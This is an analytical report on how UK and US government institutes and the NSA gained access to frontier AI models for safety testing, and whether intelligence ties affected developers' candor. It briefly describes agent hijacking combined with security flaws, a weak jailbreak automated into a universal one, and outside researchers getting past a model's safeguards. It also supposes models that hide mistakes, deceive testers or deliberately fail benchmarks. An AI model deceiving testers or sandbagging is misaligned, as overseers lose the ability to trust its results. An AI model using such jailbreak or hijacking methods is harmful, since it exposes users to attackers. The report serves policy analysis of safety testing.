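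Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute had estimated in February that models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

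Anthropic gave an institute led by a former GCHQ official this access to a model whose main danger was in GCHQ's own field. If intelligence ties generally made developers withhold models, this would have been an obvious one to withhold. But the institute measured the model's abilities itself, so its results don't show how much Anthropic told the institute about its internal findings. Publication also benefited Anthropic, because the results supported its account of how powerful the model was.

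### What the institute did not receive

The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained and created. This seems to conflict with the institute's claim of "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both could be partly true if researchers learn a lot about safeguards from working with a company's engineers but little about its training data and methods. The institute doesn't explain what "privileged access" covers.

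The institute also lacked access to model weights when TIME profiled it in January 2025. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour could only take place inside the labs, and that the institute would ask for weights again if it needed them.

It is unclear which other models the institute missed. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release. The minister declined to say in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), citing "commercial and security sensitivities". The known cases of access come largely from the companies and the institute, which wanted to publicise them, so they probably make cooperation look more complete than it was.

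### Whether access fell as the ties grew

| Period | Intelligence ties | Known access |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to spring 2024 | GCHQ's director on the advisory board | Early access from Google DeepMind, but reportedly not from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta |
| Late 2024 | No known change | Early tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| 2025 | New name, more visible work with the NCSC, a director from GCHQ | Unprotected models and internal safeguard documents; Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release |
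| January to August 2026 | More joint work with the NCSC | Mythos Preview, companies' internal monitors, an agreement with Microsoft |

The institute's access to models generally increased as its intelligence ties grew, at least until autumn 2026, when it lacked access to some new models, including Mythos 5.1. This counts against the idea that intelligence ties are enough to stop developers from cooperating. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because developers might have shared even more with an institute without them.

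The institute also became much more skilled over the same period. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it kept growing, hiring some from the companies whose models it tested. In CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, Marta Granados Hernández, a policy fellow funded by Google, credits this recruitment with building trust.

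Skilled testers also found weaknesses that developers could then fix, which raised *B*, the benefit of disclosing, in the decision rule above. This is the best-supported explanation for the growth in 2025, since OpenAI and Anthropic both described specific examples.

The American institute probably helped too. It signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the joint tests with Britain followed within months. Meta had raised the difficulty of cooperating with a foreign government, and American companies may have found this easier when they worked through their own.

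The institute never had regulatory power, so its lack of power explains less of the change, though it may explain why companies were willing to cooperate at all. Officials thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them, and Irving told TIME that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". Companies may also have cooperated to make legislation look unnecessary. The Labour government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and planned to give the institute a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

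The institute has also consistently reported in private, often withholding its results on grounds of security and intellectual property, which protects developers from embarrassment. But The Star also reports that it shares much of its unpublished research with companies and certain government agencies. Developers who accepted this arrangement apparently worried more about publicity than about those agencies.

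No developer or official appears to have said publicly that the GCHQ link itself made companies share more or less. The companies came closest to praising it in posts from September 2025. Anthropic valued governments' expertise in "cybersecurity, intelligence analysis, and threat modeling", and OpenAI valued their national security expertise, but both were also writing about the American institute and neither named GCHQ. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". Granados Hernández attributes that strength to Britain's membership of Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If she is right, intelligence ties could have helped the institute indirectly, by making American officials more comfortable with American companies sharing models abroad.

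The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) made a different complaint about the closer security ties. It objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory because of the risks of using frontier AI in defence and national security.

In the press release announcing the institute's new name and security partnerships, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working closely with the institute. The release also announced an agreement between Anthropic and the British government on using AI in public services, so he had good reason to be gracious. But Anthropic gave the institute much more over the following year than it had before.

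## The US testing agreements, 2024 to May 2026

The American institute also moved closer to national security agencies as it gained access to models. It had testing agreements with two developers in August 2024 and with five by May 2026.

### The first agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute would use this access for joint research on capabilities and risks, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST did not mention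 any commitment by the companies to share their own test results.

Eight weeks later, the Biden administration divided the testing of AI models between civilian and national security agencies. The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) made the institute the government's main contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests. Other agencies would run the classified tests. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with hacking, and the Energy Department took charge of testing for nuclear risks.

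The memorandum also required the institute to report any risks found in its early tests to the developer, the president's national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. At least once a year, the institute had to send the president a summary of findings from safety assessments "conducted by or shared with" it, which would include a developer's own tests if the developer shared them. From October 2024, a developer that volunteered an alarming internal finding therefore had reason to expect that a summary would reach the White House. The first summary was due in July 2025, under a different president, and the institute may never have written it.

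On 20 November 2024, the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

- the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
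- the National Institutes of Health

The institute chairs the taskforce. Members jointly develop tests and assess risks, and they carry out red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

The NSA was thus involved less than three months after the first agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic could have withdrawn without breaking any contract, but both stayed. In December the American and British institutes published findings from their joint test of OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises these findings. The test is weak evidence about the taskforce's effect because OpenAI had probably agreed to it before the taskforce existed.

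### The new name and mission in 2025

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute CAISI on 3 June 2025. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the mission he gave CAISI was mostly about national security. CAISI would coordinate with the Intelligence Community and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to develop and carry out tests. It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign models.

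Much of this was already in place. The institute had been the main contact for developers since the previous October, its agreements were still voluntary, and its own tests were still unclassified. The NSA had been in the taskforce for six months. Lutnick also said in his statement that CAISI would regularly work with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A developer worried about losing foreign customers had more reason to be concerned about that bureau than about the Intelligence Community.

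The list of risks changed too. The 2024 memorandum had required the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This could reduce disclosure for a reason unrelated to intelligence agencies, because if CAISI asks mainly about hacking and weapons, a developer has less reason to mention that its model deceived the company's own testers.

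### What the developers said they gained

OpenAI gave the most detailed example of how CAISI had helped it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and learned how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

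At first, OpenAI's other protections seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This was a real benefit, but it required little candor from OpenAI, because CAISI found the flaws itself. The internal policy guidance and monitors' reasoning that OpenAI shared that year went to the British institute. Since both institutes had intelligence ties, those ties don't explain why the British one received this material. A more likely reason is that the British team was testing safeguards against biological misuse, work for which such material was useful.

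Anthropic was more forthcoming with CAISI, giving it the same lists of known vulnerabilities and descriptions of safeguards that it gave the British institute. Government testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic used the result to improve its defences. Anthropic said it was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

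Jack Clark of Anthropic told Congress that the company needed government expertise. In *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to a House committee, he called Anthropic's national security expertise "limited relative to the federal government". He asked Congress to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and to fund specialists in both AI and national security. He also wanted more classified computing for the government's tests. A committee member had asked how to stop developers from gaming the tests, and classified computers would help the government keep its methods secret from them.

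A company worried about exposing its models to intelligence agencies would be unlikely to ask for more classified testing. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want good relations with them. Clark reported in the same answers that all 18 US intelligence agencies had deployed Claude Gov, its line of models for national security customers.

### Nuclear safeguards

Anthropic's work on nuclear weapons risks is the clearest case of a developer needing knowledge it could get only from the government. A tester can't tell whether a model gives away dangerous nuclear information without knowing which information is dangerous, and much of that is classified. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile.

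The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.

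Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025 (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)). Anthropic and the NNSA could not simply test it on real examples, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. So Anthropic used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier in response.

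In these tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real conversations, however, it wrongly flagged some discussions of current events during a period of heavy news about the Middle East. A second system reviewed several flagged conversations together and identified these discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

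Anthropic continued this work even though the rules made onward sharing likely. The October 2024 memorandum required the Energy Department to send the president a summary of its nuclear findings on each model at least once a year. It also required agencies that tested AI systems to give the institute their results within 30 days. The benefit of disclosing (*B* in the decision rule above) was unusually large because no private company could have supplied the NNSA's list.

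But Anthropic had to reveal little that the NNSA could not find by testing. It gave the agency access to models and the scores of a classifier they had built together, but did not share its users' conversations. The NNSA is also not an intelligence agency, so the case is better evidence about working with secret parts of government in general than about working with the NSA.

### The agreements of May 2026

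In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May and resigned in July.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and support testing in classified settings. Officials from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

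One stated purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI, so the companies knew when they signed that CAISI would share some of what it learned with others in government. NSA staff could also help test their models, since the NSA was a founding member of the taskforce.

CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed. Both companies accepted the new terms after more than a year of working with the institute, which is better evidence that they were comfortable with it than a first signature would be.

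Microsoft presented the institutes' intelligence ties as an advantage. It wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the American and British institutes and the agencies they work with. The company promised to develop test methods and datasets with CAISI, but did not promise to share its internal findings.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, and neither it nor the White House immediately gave Reuters an explanation. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* connects the removal to a struggle among the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and officials close to industry over who would control AI policy. Two people told Transformer that CAISI continued testing models.

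### More than 40 evaluations

NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is the best public measure of how much access CAISI has had, but it does not show how many models CAISI tested before release, because some evaluations may have taken place afterwards and several may have covered the same model. NIST did not break the total down by developer, or say how long testers had with each model or how many models had no safeguards. It did not count how often developers refused CAISI's requests. The total also does not show how much of their internal testing developers reported to CAISI, if any.

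A company might discover during training that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, then give CAISI the finished model without mentioning it. CAISI would count this as an evaluation, and the company could truthfully say it had cooperated. CAISI would need to compare the company's statements with its internal records to know whether it had been candid, but CAISI has no legal power to demand those records.

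### Political pressure to sign

Developers had political reasons to sign at both stages. In August 2024, California's legislature was days from voting on a broad AI bill (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed his company's agreement and said it was important that testing "happens at the national level" (SC Magazine). A working federal arrangement would give companies an argument against state rules.

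The pressure was greater in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Washington in the preceding weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The day before the new agreements, news organisations reported that the White House was considering requiring government clearance for new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A voluntary agreement must have looked attractive by comparison. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, also mentions recent Pentagon deals with large technology companies, which gave those companies another reason to please the administration.

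This does not prove that the companies signed reluctantly, since they may also have wanted the testing. But pressure of this kind is much better at getting companies to sign than at making them candid, because officials can see at once whether a company has signed but may never learn that it left out an internal finding. A company that wanted to satisfy the White House and still protect itself would sign, hand over its models and be selective about what else it shared. A company that distrusted intelligence agencies might do the same. The growth from two agreements to five is therefore good evidence that the ties did not stop developers from giving access, but almost no evidence about whether the ties made developers less candid.

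Transformer found that the developers' safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. Developers might have told CAISI less, but CAISI also had about a sixth of the British institute's funding and less than a third of its staff. Some of its findings may also have been classified, so this evidence is inconclusive too.

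Outsiders soon had even less information. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a formal role in testing. That same month, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the administration to reconsider. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports and the removal of the agreements from the website.

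## The NSA's role in US model testing since June 2026

Until June 2026, the NSA took part in tests that CAISI led. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the NSA's director the power to decide which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. The order left the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, with an advisory role. This is AI developers' closest tie to an intelligence agency so far, so they should be more likely to become less candid under this arrangement than in Britain or under the earlier American agreements. But the government has disclosed so little about the programme that outsiders don't know which developers have joined it.

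### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the order gave the departments of the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up the testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, required them to consult Commerce through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

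Clause (a) requires the departments to maintain a classified process for benchmarking how well models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its own model scored.

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. Commerce is not on the list. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its errors.

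Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote that developers cannot opt out of this step: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*). That is certainly true of a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. The NSA would find it much harder to label an unreleased model that the developer had not shown to anyone in government.

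Clause (b), the voluntary part, directed the departments to design a framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that gave access for three days would still comply.

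The clause also asks for nothing except access. It doesn't mention the developer's own test results or its logs.

The order gives "the Federal Government" access to models, subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk means that officials or contractors might steal or leak a model, and terms on use could limit what agencies do with a model while they have it. The order leaves the details of these requirements to the framework and does not limit which agencies may learn the results. Under a standard provision, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law.

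Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system without authority from Congress anyway. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary arrangements tend to become less voluntary, and that companies may face informal pressure if they stay out.

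The government restricted two developers' models within the month. It issued its export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially limit GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). Neither restriction can have come from the framework, which did not exist yet, though the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats both as proof that the voluntary programme was really a licensing regime. But a developer deciding what to tell the NSA that summer had just seen that the government could limit a release without a licensing law. In the decision rule above, this raises *q*, the chance that a disclosure leads to action against the developer.

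### The contest between Commerce and the intelligence agencies

In May, while CAISI was signing its new agreements, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were disputing who should evaluate models. *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, a Nextgov/FCW article that cites the Washington Post on the dispute, reports that sources expected the NSA to handle classified testing of models that companies volunteered. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he wanted Commerce to have a role too.

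Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May at an event that executives from several companies had planned to attend. He cancelled it hours beforehand, saying he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed the revised order twelve days later without a ceremony, Newsday reports.

The main change was a cut in the period of government access from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A LessWrong post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, includes a comparison with the leaked draft that found that the access period was the only major difference.

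The companies' objections in May are useful evidence. The Washington Times (2026) relays reports that companies feared the longer period would delay products or stop them sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. It names Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks as reported opponents of the draft, and OpenAI as a reported supporter. None of these objections concerned the NSA, which kept its central role in the signed order.

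Developers had an unusually good chance to object to the NSA's role, because the president rewrote the order partly to suit them. They used their influence to shorten the testing instead, which suggests that delay worried them more than who would do the tests. But they may have complained about the agency in private, or thought that trying to remove it was hopeless.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

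A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order (relayed in Gizmodo: *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI would continue testing models internally. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The week before, OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened.

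Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and said he wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its mission and, "to the extent possible", publish its research, because open findings help other researchers and evaluators.

The halt removed the risk that CAISI would publish something embarrassing, which could in theory make developers more candid, but the effect was probably small. Budd cited two CAISI evaluations, both about weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. American developers had little to fear from reports like these and may have wanted them to continue.

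The shift from CAISI to the NSA could matter more for findings unrelated to hacking, because the NSA's benchmark covers only hacking ability. If the government hears less about other problems, such as models that deceive their testers, a lack of official interest would explain it at least as well as developers' fear of an intelligence agency.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials presented the final version to invited companies and told them that the White House would not publish it.

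The order doesn't require this secrecy, because it classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which contains the terms on confidentiality and access. A White House official told Axios that the administration didn't have to broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Companies that were not at the preview therefore had to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry worries that they would stay out for this reason. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that even the evaluation criteria and the trusted partners' identities would remain hidden.

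The largest developers have read the confidentiality terms, so mainly smaller companies have to guess what the terms say. That uncertainty may have kept some of them from volunteering, a problem that stems from secrecy and has little to do with spying.

The White House also told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of these models therefore do not have to deal with the NSA before release, but the exclusion leaves a large gap in the testing. Testing before release is especially valuable for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

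Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and the White House science office. It wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

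The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies had worried about this in May, and by the autumn Britain's institute lacked some of the newest models.

### Which developers take part

No official or developer appears to have published a list of participants. The best guide is each company's involvement in related arrangements.

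| Developer | Had a CAISI agreement by May 2026 | Commented on the draft framework | Named among companies given the details | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
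| xAI | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

The names of the companies given the details come from the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, which describes them as taking part in the process. That may mean only that they attended the briefing. The list may also be incomplete, because the White House said it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft.

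The September accord is separate and nonbinding, and signing it does not commit a company to the NSA's tests. On 3 December its signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and accepted deadlines for internal controls, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These steps could improve safety without giving the NSA any information.

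The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," and described many conversations with frontier companies. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, he did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it before release.

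The strongest claim that the programme is active comes from a critic, Protect Democracy, whose *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new frontier models are already going through the secret review. The group was suing to find out what the review involved, so its allegation is not first-hand evidence. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore probably give some access, much as they did before June. How much they tell the NSA about their own tests is unknown.

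### Whether secrecy encourages disclosure

Customers, investors and plaintiffs' lawyers are unlikely to read a classified assessment, so an alarming score in one damages a developer's reputation less than a published score would. In the decision rule, this secrecy lowers *C*, the cost of action that follows a disclosure, while the agency's expertise may raise *B*, the benefit.

Keeping the benchmark itself secret also makes the test more accurate. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them, or to fail them and stay below the threshold. Attackers might also learn something from a published list of tasks.

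The same secrecy can make the tests much less useful to the developer. The British institute and the National Nuclear Security Administration both gave developers findings they could act on, but the order doesn't require the NSA to do so. Even if the NSA shares a classified assessment, most employees at AI companies lack the clearance to read it, as the LessWrong post points out. A developer that receives only a label doesn't learn what to fix and has little reason to volunteer more information next time.

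A developer also can't easily dispute the result. According to Ropes & Gray, it may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, and the public can't comment on the criteria, although it usually can when the federal government sets a standard. If the NSA rated a model as dangerous because it broke into a simulated network with no active defenders, a developer that knew the reason could offer its own results against better-protected networks. Without knowing the reason, it might decide that sharing any internal results could only make matters worse.

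The secrecy therefore probably makes developers more comfortable letting the NSA run its own tests, but less inclined to explain what they found in their own. The NSA could change this by showing a few cleared employees at each company how its model succeeded, without revealing the whole benchmark.

### The NSA as both tester and user

The NSA, which decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, also wants these models for its own work. It already uses versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Another presidential directive in June told the NSA and other intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships"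 with industry and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

This gives developers a reason for caution that they wouldn't have with a purely civilian tester. If a company tells the NSA that its new model has found a flaw in a widely used router, the company probably wants the manufacturer to fix it quickly, while some people at the NSA may prefer to exploit it first. The order also gives the agency a say in repairs, by making its director an adviser to a new clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. A developer unsure whether the NSA would favor repair or exploitation might report the flaw directly to the manufacturer and tell the NSA later or not at all.

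A developer might also fear pressure to drop its limits on military use. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some of its own. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA obtained exceptions and continued to use Anthropic's models despite the dispute.

Because the NSA also uses frontier models, it could be a more sympathetic tester. Parts of the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute, which gave it a reason to oppose similar restrictions. A developer that expects the NSA to defend its own access to a model has less to fear from showing that the model is powerful. The NSA is also a prestigious customer, and companies competing for government contracts may be glad to demonstrate the capabilities that the benchmark measures. They might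 then be frank about a model's hacking ability but still say little about whether it obeys instructions.

Foreign developers have less to gain from this. Ropes & Gray expects that submitting models to an American signals intelligence agency could raise data sovereignty and national security concerns in their home countries. Their governments might object even if the companies were willing.

The order's terms on "use" could remove part of the conflict, for example by barring the NSA from taking a model it received for testing and using it in operations against foreign networks. Only the government and the companies it briefed know whether the framework includes such a rule.

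## The export-control order against Anthropic's models, June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Accounts of the decision focus on Commerce, the Treasury and the White House, and barely mention intelligence agencies. The episode therefore helps show what a developer could fear from government even if AI institutes had no intelligence ties.

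### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had let both governments test its safeguards before the launch. The US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) said officials had made clear to Anthropic that the launch would be the first test case for the new executive order.

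Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, whose classifiers pass risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

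On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (GovConWire, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

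### A private letter that needs no published reasons

The government did not publish the order or name its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such a letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

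Because the letter is a notice to one company and not a general rule, Commerce does not have to publish it or explain it to anyone else. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. According to Just Security, no earlier letter had been nearly as broad as the one to Anthropic.

Members of Congress were unsure which power Commerce had used. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Liccardo's office, House members asked the department to confirm that it had relied on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, not weapons of mass destruction. They also asked how Commerce distinguishes between advanced models, so that other developers could tell whether their models might be restricted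 next. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan.

The government published no reasons for the order, so some people suspected it was singling Anthropic out. The Defense Department had already designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, in the dispute over military uses such as automated weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic's lawsuit over the designation was still pending in mid-June, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

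Hostility to Anthropic seems to have been at most part of the administration's motive, since within two weeks of the order the government had asked OpenAI to limit a model too. If hostility had been the whole motive, a developer on better terms with the White House would have had little reason to become less candid.

### Where the damaging information came from

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, rather than after an admission by Anthropic. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers.

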